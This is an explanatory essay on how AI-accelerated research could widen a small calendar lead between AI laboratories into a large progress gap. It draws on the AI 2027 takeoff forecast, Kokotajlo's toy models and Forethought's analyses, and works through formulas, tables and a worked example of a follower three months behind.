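# How compounding research speedups can turn a small AI head start into a decisive lead

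## Research speedups, milestones and what a lead is

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own systems to help with AI research. If those systems speed up the work that produces their successors, the laboratory that gets them first may improve faster than its rivals, and a small head start may grow. In an example with illustrative figures, two laboratories are three months apart. In March the leader finishes an AI that does all the coding in its research, and the laboratory as a whole now advances five times as fast as its human staff could alone. The follower has the same AI in June. It is still three months behind on the calendar, but in those three months the leader has made fifteen months' worth of progress at the human pace, and that is now the gap between them. The dispute is over whether such a gap could grow until the follower can no longer compete.

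### Computing power and software

A developer can improve its AI by spending more on computing power ("compute") to train or run it. It can also improve the software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn a given amount of compute into capability. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-writers published in April 2025, attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms. These include changes of paradigm, such as the move from game-playing agents to large language models.

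*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement behind the scenario's numbers, concentrates on software because the feedback is fastest there. A laboratory can use a better algorithm almost at once to train a better AI, which can then work on the next algorithm, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. The forecast therefore holds training compute fixed and estimates how much software improvements alone would advance AI.

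Speeding up software research speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. By June 2027 in the scenario, AI makes software research ten times as fast, but chips still arrive at their usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress runs with AI assistance than without it. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the speedup on any single task. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI able to replace the best coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only about five times as fast, because people would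 still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

Their exact definition compares two versions of one project. One version uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research, the other does not, and neither may add much compute. The multiplier is the number of weeks the version without AI needs to match one week of progress by the version with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the human workforce in the version without AI by projecting OpenBrain's workforce from past growth, and they use the same projection for every company. Otherwise a laboratory could raise its multiplier by dismissing researchers it no longer needed.

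The common baseline also makes a leader and a follower comparable, because both can measure their progress in human-only years. A human-only year is the software progress that human researchers would make in a year with fixed hardware and no AI help.

A multiplier measures relative speed, so a high one does not guarantee much absolute progress. AI 2027 illustrates this with the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Suppose the cost halves every year under human research, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs hit them after 18 to 37 days.

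Lifland took the point to its extreme in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. An AI with a multiplier of a million would achieve very little in a field already close to the limits of algorithmic efficiency, he said, although the same AI would speed up today's research enormously. He conceded that the team's original model of the years before full coding automation had ignored this and equated a doubled multiplier with doubled progress. The forecast for the later period avoids the mistake. It starts from the time that humans would need for one particular stretch of research, with that stretch's difficulties included, and applies the multiplier to that time. (Lifland now calls the multiplier "uplift".)

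### The milestones of the April 2025 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide progress towards superintelligence into steps between four milestones. A **superhuman coder** does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. 5% of the company's compute must be enough to run thirty agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's top coder. Humans still direct the research. A **superhuman AI researcher** does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers as the superhuman coder. That job includes research taste, which means choosing the right experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

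A **superintelligent AI researcher** is vastly better at AI research than the best human. In the forecast, "vastly" means that if a company's best researcher is n times as skilled as its median one, the AI is n² times as skilled as the best. **Artificial superintelligence** is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The takeoff is the period from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence.

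The table gives the forecast's inputs, with the dates from the scenario's "race" ending, in which OpenBrain does not slow down.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Median human-only time to the next milestone | 80% interval | Date in AI 2027, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | August 2027 |
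| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | December 2027 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly one, in which case the step in the first row takes no time. The 4 years and the interval in that row apply otherwise.

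The three medians add up to 118 human-only years. Yet the forecast's median for the whole takeoff is about one calendar year, because the simulation divides the human-only time by a multiplier that keeps rising between milestones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the human-only time for the first step by weighing several cases. If the superhuman coder lacks only the right training environments, human engineers could build those in about two years. If the missing skills require much more compute or a scientific advance, they guess the step would take about five years.

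The 19 years come out of a formula. It assumes that each doubling of all the research effort spent so far improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. Suppose that it takes 10 human-only years in total to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and 5 more to get from there to the superhuman AI researcher. Cumulative effort has then grown from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step is by definition twice as large, so effort must grow by that factor twice:

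15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 human-only years.

Using 10 years instead of 5 makes the factor 2 and the result 20 × 2² − 20 = 60. Changing this one guess triples the answer, and the new value is still well within the forecast's range. For the last step they use the same type of formula with a jump about one and a half times as large, and the simulation's median is 95 years. They think the upper end, a million years, is probably too high.

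These estimates are mostly judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their multiplier of 5 as "just a guess", and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were rougher than the multipliers, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding about three to five years later, in large part because its makers expect less help from AI before that point. The older inputs are still useful for working through a race by hand, with one multiplier per milestone and one human-only time per step. Section 4 tests how much the results depend on the multipliers.

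### Leads in months and gaps in progress

"Three months ahead" describes a calendar lead, the number of months the follower needs to reach the level the leader has today. The progress gap is the difference between the two laboratories' accumulated research progress, measured in human-only years. As long as both laboratories work at the human pace, a three-month lead equals a gap of 0.25 human-only years, which is probably why people confuse the two measures without noticing. In the opening example, if neither laboratory had any help from AI before its superhuman coder, the calendar lead is three months in both March and June, but the progress gap grows from 0.25 to 1.25 human-only years.

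The calendar lead also depends on how fast the follower moves. A follower with a multiplier of 5 covers those 1.25 human-only years in three months. With a multiplier of 2.5, perhaps because its AI is weaker, it would take six months. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027, and its AIs give it a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. AI 2027 projects that the lead will grow, partly because export controls keep DeepCent short of chips.

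A rival can be behind in more than research progress. RAND, the American policy research organisation, has modelled two economies competing over advanced AI, with separate gaps for the quality of the technology, how intensively each side deploys it, and hardware capacity. The progress gap corresponds most closely to the gap in quality. A laboratory could be many human-only years ahead in software but have too few chips to make much use of it.

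A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A research lead is not by definition such an advantage, however many human-only years it amounts to. Somebody has to turn the research into military, economic or political strength before others respond. Officials in AI 2027 wonder whether a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattack, but the scenario offers no calculation showing that six months would be enough.

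### From *Superintelligence* to AI 2027

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the argument, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises the relevant chapter for an online reading group. Leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and Bostrom argues that the speed of the takeoff determines how much such a lead matters. If the takeoff accelerates, a project that begins just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap would narrow if ideas spread quickly or if a government confiscated the winnings.

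The acceleration comes from what Bostrom called the crossover, the point after which the AI supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on takeoff speed, describes a loop of self-improvement that begins there. Grace argued that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore presumably improving about as fast as the project. A leader would then start to gain a substantial private advantage only once its own AIs do most of its research.

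Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who dissented in the same discussion, doubted that a small group would get that far, because new technologies usually spread and a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than everybody else together. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Outcompeting the world is much harder than beating one rival laboratory. A leader could pull far ahead of its nearest follower and remain a minor part of the world economy, so Christiano's objection is more to the claim that the lead would be decisive than to the claim that it would grow.

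Bostrom's critics also thought it unrealistic that a single project would suddenly leap ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) answered in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gradual takeoff might be enough to produce a decisive lead. He later found a flaw in one of his main arguments and revised it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

AI 2027 puts numbers and dates on the race, with the other companies starting three to nine months behind OpenBrain. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a single clear leader in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had begun using far more compute before the others did. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have foreseen one if it had realised how widely compute would be spread.

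## Why the same lead in months becomes a larger gap in progress

One popular argument, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as part of a "dominance doctrine", holds that once AI does the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available AI systems are at AI research. On this view, any gap between the leading developer and the others then grows at an ever faster rate, until the others have no hope of closing it.

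If a laboratory's pace depends only on its AI, the leader's gap in progress may become enormous, but its lead in months stays the same. A follower that reaches the leader's present level will advance from there exactly as fast as the leader did, so it will reach every later level the same number of months late. Kokotajlo once overlooked this difference and later corrected his mistake.

### Kokotajlo's toy model and its flaw

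In 2019, Kokotajlo used history to argue that a decisive lead is possible in a soft takeoff. By soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. He argued that at several points in the last 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moves ten to a hundred times as fast in a soft takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as 30 years did then. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, so the remaining question was whether a front-runner could keep one for a few years.

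Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a small head start could grow. In the model, several projects make discoveries at different rates and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard. The front-runner may produce only a small part of all discoveries, but it can use more ideas than any single rival because everybody shares the published ones and it has the largest hoard. It also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second-place project does, so its advantage grows. Kokotajlo noted that the effect would be stronger if projects with more ideas also found new ones faster.

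In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, written in early 2021, Kokotajlo identified a mistake in this step of his original argument. The toy model measures a lead in ideas, but the argument about fleets and conquest requires a lead in years. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay one year ahead. Many readers had criticized this step, but as far as he could tell, none had caught the mistake.

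Suppose two projects keep all their ideas to themselves, and each finds new ideas in proportion to the ideas it already has, so its stock doubles every year. The leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100. The leader is 100 ideas ahead and one year ahead, since the follower will have 200 ideas in a year. Five years later, the leader has 6,400 ideas and the follower has 3,200. The lead in ideas has grown from 100 to 3,200, but the follower is still one year behind.

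Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating one after the other up a highway on-ramp. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway, but the distance between them has grown. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, for example, the first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later.

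### Two identical laboratories

The same reasoning works for any pattern of acceleration. Let S be a laboratory's accumulated progress in human-only years, and let m(S) be the progress multiplier it has at that level. Its progress then follows the rule

dS/dt = m(S),

with time in years.

Let F(t) be the leader's progress at time t. The follower is identical and works in isolation, but it is L years behind, so its progress at time t is F(t − L). It passes through the same levels at the same speeds, L years later each time. The calendar lead therefore stays at L. The progress gap is whatever the leader has achieved in the last L years:

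F(t) − F(t − L) = L × the leader's average multiplier over the last L years.

The three-month lead that is worth 0.25 human-only years at the human pace is worth 6.25 at a sustained multiplier of 25.

The leader has to sustain a higher multiplier for the gap to widen. If its multiplier jumps from 5 to 25 overnight, the gap the next morning is still 1.25 human-only years, because that is how much progress the leader made over the previous three months. The gap then widens over the next three months, while only the leader has the better AI. When the follower's multiplier also reaches 25, the gap stops growing at 6.25 human-only years. A further jump by the leader would start it growing again.

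The derivation does not imply that the multiplier must rise. If it fell back to 1 because good ideas had become scarce, the gap would shrink to 0.25 human-only years and the follower would still be three months behind.

Speeding up other kinds of research also turns the same lead in months into a larger gap in progress. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate, which matters because nuclear deterrence relies partly on submarines that are hard to find. The paper does not compare two countries in this example, but by the same arithmetic, a country one year behind would be missing ten years of progress at the old rate.

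Research speedups also make targets expressed in months hard to interpret. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories if they act against evasion of export controls and the copying of American models. That lead equals one to two years of human-only software progress at a multiplier of 1, but 25 to 50 years if the leader has worked at a multiplier of 25 throughout.

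### Differences and ratios

Some writers measure a lead as a ratio, which can stay the same while the difference grows. The projects whose ideas double every year keep a ratio of two to one, however many ideas separate them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an economic example in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will still be eight times as large in a century.

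The ratio widens when growth itself speeds up with size. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and a is a constant that both economies share. Suppose that the formula has the larger economy reaching infinite output after ten years and the smaller one after eleven. (A real economy would hit some limit before then.) The larger economy starts out 10% bigger than the smaller. After nine years it is twice as big, and after 9.9 years it is eleven times as big, but it is one year ahead the whole time. A constant lead in months can therefore go with a runaway ratio as well as a runaway difference.

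*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), the RAND study of two competing economies, measures the technology gap as a difference of logarithms, which depends only on the ratio of their technology levels. By this measure, two projects with 6,400 and 3,200 ideas are as far apart as two with 200 and 100. A claim that the gap grows on this measure is therefore stronger than a claim that it grows in human-only years. In the model, an existing technology gap can widen the gap further, as can differences in how widely each economy uses AI. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, varying the strength of these effects and of the forces that help a follower catch up. In some simulations the economies converge, and in others a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance.

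### Research that everyone can use

In practice, both laboratories also read published papers and use public software, which the comparison so far has left out. Kokotajlo extends his car analogy to cover this. If the leading project makes only 10% of its discoveries in-house and gets the other 90% from public work, it is like a car that gets 90% of its acceleration from a strong wind, which pushes equally on the second car. The first car's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

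To put numbers on this, let p(t) be the flow of public progress, which both laboratories receive in full:

dS/dt = m(S) + p(t).

Each laboratory's own contribution m(S) still depends on how far it has got, but the public flow depends only on the date. Write v for the total speed m(S) + p(t), and suppose the gap is small enough that both laboratories have nearly the same v. The calculation then takes three steps:

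1. The leader is faster than the follower only because its own research is further along. If m′(S) is the extra speed a laboratory gains per unit of progress, the gap grows at the proportional rate m′(S).
2. The total speed grows for two reasons: the laboratories advance, and the public flow increases. Its proportional rate of growth is m′(S) + p′(t)/v, where p′(t) is the rate at which the public flow increases.
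3. The calendar lead is the gap divided by the speed, so its proportional rate of growth is the first rate minus the second. The m′(S) terms cancel and leave −p′(t)/v.

The calendar lead therefore shrinks whenever public research speeds up. Suppose that all progress becomes ten times as fast and the public share stays at 90%, as in Kokotajlo's example. The calendar lead then falls by a factor of 10 to the power 0.9, or about 7.9, so a lead of 12 months drops to about 1.5 months, while the gap in ideas grows by a factor of 10 to the power 0.1, or about 1.26. These results agree with his description of the two cars, although he gave no figures beyond the 90% and 10%.

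The next table repeats the calculation for other public shares. The results are illustrative and assume that the speedup takes much longer than the lead.

| Public share of progress | A 12-month lead after a tenfold speedup | Growth of the gap in ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 months | 10 times |
| 50% | 3.8 months | 3.2 times |
| 70% | 2.4 months | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.5 months | 1.26 times |
| 100% | 1.2 months | none |

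In the bottom row, the leader's lead in ideas stays the same, and a follower moving ten times as fast covers that gap in a tenth of the time.

This shrinkage undid much of Kokotajlo's original argument. He now thought that for a project responsible for only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. Replying to a comment, he described the new conclusion as close to the opposite of the old one, at least for a takeoff spread over many organisations. He still thought that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In the 70% row, the nearest equivalent in the table, the gap in ideas doubles but the lead falls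 to less than two and a half months. His judgement must therefore rest on how much power such a gap would confer, which the toy model does not measure.

A large public share of progress at the start makes no difference by itself, because the formula contains only the growth of public research. Suppose again that 90% of progress is public at the start, but that public research continues at its old pace while the laboratories' own research accelerates until total speed is ten times as high. Then p′(t) is zero, so the 12-month lead stays at 12 months and the gap in ideas grows tenfold, just as it would if the laboratories used no public research.

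Much then depends on whether shared knowledge speeds up along with private research. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend on social processes that may not accelerate as much as technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a front-runner but was unsure it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinkage. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* went further and expected leaks to fall sharply. The commenter thought that once AIs do the research, hardly any humans would know the important secrets, and that it would be easier to stop AIs from leaking than a whole industry of people.

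Forethought is more inclined to expect knowledge to spread, partly because companies reveal information when they sell their products. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with the computing power spent on each answer. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. It is most uncertain about how strongly knowledge will spread after advanced AI arrives.

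In the particular case of a short burst of progress inside a few secretive laboratories, I read the formula as favouring those who doubt the lead would shrink, because outsiders would have little time to publish anything that keeps pace.

 A takeoff spread over several years and the whole economy gives public research much more time to accelerate.

### When the lead grows in months too

For the calendar lead to grow, something must make the follower slower than the leader was at the same level. Call the follower's speed as a fraction of the leader's speed at that level the relative research pace, k. Each month the leader moves ahead by an amount that took it one month and will take the follower 1/k months. In the same month the follower works off one month of its backlog. The lead therefore grows by

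1/k − 1 months per month.

With k = 1 the lead doesn't grow, which is the earlier result. With k = 0.8 it grows by a quarter of a month each month, so a three-month lead becomes a six-month lead after a year.

This formula does not include the multiplier, so a follower with k = 0.8 loses three months per year whether AI has made research twice as fast or two hundred times as fast. In a takeoff that lasts only a year, a moderately slower follower does not have time to fall many more months behind, but each of those months may contain a great deal of progress.

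Less computing power is one reason for a low k, and Kokotajlo's review lists several others. The best researchers and investors may prefer the project they know to be ahead, and a product with more users may supply its maker with more data. Large companies with a technological lead also often find ways to slow competitors, for instance by lobbying for regulations that make it harder to enter the market.

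A leader can also gain months by keeping its discoveries secret while still using everyone else's. Suppose two equally good laboratories start level, each produce one unit of progress a year, never duplicate each other's discoveries, and publish everything. Both advance by two units a year. If one stops publishing, it still advances by two, but the other advances by only one. After a year the secretive laboratory is one unit ahead, and its rival needs 12 months to reach the same point. If the rival then stops publishing too, both advance by one unit a year and the lead stays at 12 months.

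The advantage is much smaller in a large public field. If other researchers publish another eight units a year, the secretive laboratory advances by ten units and its rival by nine, so the lead after a year is only about 1.3 months.

However, Kokotajlo's review acknowledges that a project that keeps its innovations secret forgoes the income from selling them, and that competitors who sell theirs may overtake it. Christiano had raised this objection in 2019, arguing that companies get much of their technology by paying for other companies' private work, so a project that hoards its own will have less money to buy what it needs. Forethought makes a similar point about countries. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it.

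Kokotajlo replied to Christiano that a project might not need the income for some years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had not yet made a profit at the time, but its parent company kept funding it. A laboratory can also sell access to an AI without revealing how it built it, much as Google sells advertising on a search engine whose algorithms it keeps secret, although rivals can still learn something from the AI's answers.

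## A worked example: a follower three months behind

This example compares two identical laboratories that work in isolation, both using Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 inputs. The leader has a superhuman coder in month 0, and the follower has the same AI in month 3. The follower also reaches every later milestone three months late, because its pace depends only on its own AI. The gap in research progress depends on how long the leader spends on each stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not forecast such a race, so the follower's results are illustrative arithmetic from their published inputs.

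### How long each stage takes

Human researchers would need four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. The laboratory would do that work in 9.6 months with a constant multiplier of 5, or in 1.9 months with a constant multiplier of 25. The actual time must lie between the two, because the AI improves along the way.

Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate the multiplier exponentially, so equal amounts of research progress raise it by equal factors. Halfway through the work of the first stage, the multiplier is 5 × √5, or about 11. (A straight line would put it at 15.) In general, if the multiplier is a at the start of a stage and b at the end, then after a fraction x of the work it is

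m(x) = a × (b/a)^x.

Let H be the human-only time for the whole stage. A small slice dx of the stage contains H dx human-only years of work, which take H dx / m(x) calendar years. Adding up the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the stage time

T = H / ln(b/a) × (1/a − 1/b),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first stage, this is 4 / 1.609 × (0.2 − 0.04) = 0.40 years. The table compares the results with the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

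| Stage | Human-only time | Multiplier | Stage time by the formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years (4.8 months) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years (3.6 months) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (1.9 months) | 0.16 years |
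| Whole takeoff | 118 years | 5 to 2,000 | 0.85 years (10.3 months) | about 1 year |

The second and third stages match the simulation because it keeps the multipliers fixed. Each stage time is therefore proportional to the human-only time H, and the median H gives the median stage time. The first stage is shorter in the simulation because there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Including those cases lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.3, for which the formula gives 0.33 calendar years.

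Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they interpolate "over time", which could also mean that the multiplier grows exponentially with calendar time. But the second stage would then take only 0.19 years and the third 0.11, which does not match their simulated medians.

The takeoff speeds up greatly towards the end. The leader's multiplier takes three months to double from 5 to 10, but only about eight days to double from 1,000 to 2,000. On average, each doubling takes about 0.73 times as long as the one before, which is close to the ratio of roughly 0.7 that the AI Futures Project later calculated for the old forecast.

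If the leader finishes its superhuman coder in mid-March 2027, the formula puts the later milestones in early August 2027, late November 2027 and late January 2028. The first two dates agree with the race ending of AI 2027, and the third is about a month later than the date given there.

### Why the medians do not add up

The three simulated medians add up to 0.76 years, or about nine months, but the forecast's median date for artificial superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder arrives.

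The median of a total is generally not the sum of the medians, and the difference can be large when the distributions are lopsided. Suppose that each of two stages independently takes one, two or nine months, with equal chances. The median for each stage is two months. For both together, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 months, so the median is ten months, not the four months we would get by adding the two medians. It is this high because one long stage is enough to make the total long.

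Kokotajlo and Lifland's distributions are lopsided in the same way, especially the one for the last stage. As a result, their median dates for the superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027) and artificial superintelligence (April 2028) are five months apart, although the median time between the two is only about two months.

Correlation between the stages weakens the effect. If the two stages in the small example always had the same length, the total would be 2, 4 or 18 months, and its median would be 4 months, the sum of the two stages' medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland link their stages, with a correlation of 0.8 between two of the inputs, but not closely enough to make the medians add.

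Lifland gave another example on AXRP, from his newer forecasts. His median date for AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff is about 2032, and his median for AI that matches top experts at basically every cognitive task is about 2035. But his median for the time between the two milestones is only about 1.25 years.

The 10.3 months therefore apply to the case where every stage needs exactly the human-only time in the table. They are a convenient baseline for comparing two laboratories, but are somewhat shorter than the forecast's median takeoff.

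### Where the follower is at each milestone

When the leader reaches a milestone, the follower is where the leader was three months earlier. To find its multiplier there, stop the calculation partway through a stage. After t years in the stage, the multiplier m satisfies

1/m = 1/a − t × ln(b/a) / H,

and the completed fraction of the stage's work is ln(m/a) / ln(b/a).

Take the moment when the leader reaches artificial superintelligence, 10.3 months after its superhuman coder. The calculation for the follower goes as follows:

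1. The follower has had its own superhuman coder for 7.3 months. It spent the first 4.8 of them on the first stage, so it is 2.5 months, or 0.207 years, into the second.
2. Its multiplier satisfies 1/m = 1/25 − 0.207 × 2.303 / 19 = 0.0149, so m is about 67.
3. It has completed ln(67/25) / ln(10) = 43% of the second stage, or 8.1 of the 19 human-only years.
4. With the 4 years of the first stage, it has made 12.1 human-only years of progress since its superhuman coder. The leader has made 118, so the gap is about 106.

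The next table repeats this for each of the leader's milestones. It counts progress from the superhuman coder onwards.

| Leader reaches | Month | Follower's latest milestone | Follower's progress / leader's progress (human-only years) | Follower's multiplier / leader's multiplier | Progress gap (human-only years) | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 0 | none | – / 0 | at most 5 / 5 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 3 months |
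| Superhuman AI researcher | 4.8 | superhuman coder | 0.9 / 4 | 7.1 / 25 | 3.1 | 3 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 8.3 | superhuman AI researcher | 5.3 / 23 | 29 / 250 | 17.7 | 3 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 10.3 | superhuman AI researcher | 12.1 / 118 | 67 / 2,000 | 106 | 3 months |

The first row gives a range because the gap there depends on how much earlier AIs had already sped up the laboratories' research.

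When the follower finishes its superhuman coder in month 3, the leader's multiplier has doubled to 10 and the gap is 1.7 human-only years. The simpler calculation, with a constant multiplier of 5, gave 1.25 years.

The follower speeds up just as the leader did, so it reaches artificial superintelligence in month 13.3, three months after the leader. The final gap is 106 human-only years of progress, but the follower's later AIs will make most of that progress very quickly. Dividing the gap by the follower's multiplier of 67 gives about 19 months, which is too long because it assumes that the multiplier stays constant.

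If the leader's multiplier stayed at 2,000 and enough software progress remained possible, it would make another 500 human-only years of progress in those three months, and would be that far ahead when the follower reached superintelligence. The forecast's human-only times do not extend that far, so this figure is much more speculative than the others.

The formula also gives a multiplier of 9.3 for a laboratory identical to OpenBrain but two months behind it in August 2027. This is close to the multiplier of 10 that the AI 2027 scenario gives DeepCent, the Chinese company in that position. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepCent is short of chips and so isn't identical to OpenBrain.

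### The lead as a share of the takeoff

When the leader reaches artificial superintelligence, a follower six months behind is still about 16 days short of the superhuman AI researcher, with a multiplier of 17. The next table shows the same moment for leads of different lengths.

| Calendar lead | Share of the 10.3-month takeoff | Follower's latest milestone | Follower's multiplier | Progress gap (human-only years) |
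|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | superintelligent AI researcher | 430 | 70 |
| 2 months | 20% | superhuman AI researcher | 207 | 97 |
| 3 months | 29% | superhuman AI researcher | 67 | 106 |
| 6 months | 59% | superhuman coder | 17 | 115 |
| 12 months | 117% | none | at most 5 | just over 118 |

Doubling the lead from three months to six adds only nine human-only years to the gap, because the leader makes most of its progress at the end. It makes 70 of the 118 human-only years in its last month, so even a follower one month behind has a gap of 70, although it already has a superintelligent AI researcher. The followers in the lower rows have nearly the same progress gap, but their AIs are very different.

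The number of milestones between the two laboratories depends on the follower's lag as a share of the takeoff's length. If the lag is less than 19%, the follower has a superintelligent AI researcher when the leader reaches artificial superintelligence. If the lag is between 19% and 53%, the follower has only a superhuman AI researcher. Between 53% and 100%, the follower has only a superhuman coder, and above 100% it has none of these. The percentages depend on the relative lengths of the takeoff's three stages.

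If all three human-only times doubled and the multipliers stayed the same, every stage would take twice as long. A follower six months behind would then be where the three-month follower was before, 43% of the way through the second stage with a multiplier of 67. (The gap in human-only years would double, because there would be twice as much work.) A lead in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the takeoff lasts.

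Lifland said informally on AXRP that in a fast takeoff a two-month lead covers "a very wide range". He suggested that in that case chips would also be worth much more to the leader than to a competitor, so the leader might be able to buy the competitor's chips. That would leave the laboratories less evenly matched and lengthen the lead.

He also considers slower takeoffs plausible. His median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence is two years, and he gives about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. Coding automation is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so these figures do not correspond exactly to the 10.3 months. Three months is an eighth of a two-year takeoff. If the three stages kept their proportions and multipliers, the follower would already have a superintelligent AI researcher and a multiplier of about 350 when the leader's multiplier reached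 2,000. In a ten-year takeoff, the follower's multiplier would be about half the leader's.

The original forecast allows an even wider range, with an 80% interval for the arrival of artificial superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. At the early end, the takeoff lasts about three months, so the follower would only just be getting its superhuman coder when the leader reached superintelligence. At the late end, the follower's three-month lag is less than half a percent of the takeoff.

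Newer work by the AI Futures Project suggests the baseline is fast but plausible. With Lifland's inputs, its December 2025 model has a slower median takeoff than the old forecast, but still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. In its August 2026 update, the organisation again lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast takeoffs, to account for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect.

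The size of the lead is uncertain too. Kokotajlo, like Lifland, no longer expects any one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain's. The gap between countries may be larger. In the August update, Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Seven months would be 68% of the baseline takeoff. An identical follower that far behind would have a superhuman coder and a multiplier of 11 when the leader reached artificial superintelligence. But the seven-month figure is for today's models, and the gap may differ when a takeoff begins.

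### What the example leaves out

The example keeps computing power fixed, as the forecast does, but both laboratories would probably keep adding chips during the takeoff. If they added them at the same rate, the follower would have more chips at each level of software than the leader had at that level three months earlier. The follower could then run more experiments and finish each stage slightly faster, so the calendar lead would shrink a little. More chips would also help a takeoff that had stalled for lack of software ideas. Very slow takeoffs are less likely in the AI Futures Project's newer model because it includes growing compute.

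Fixed inputs also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland varied the human-only times in their simulation but not the multipliers, and they list this among its limitations. Luck could also differ between laboratories. One might find that its superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, while the other, having trained its AI differently, still has years of work to do, measured in human-only time. The follower could then overtake the leader even if neither made a mistake.

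The follower in the example learns nothing from the leader, so it has to repeat all 106 human-only years of research itself. But the leader has shown that the work can be done and may have published or sold some of the results. Copying could remove part of the follower's work, and stealing the leader's AI could remove much of it at once.

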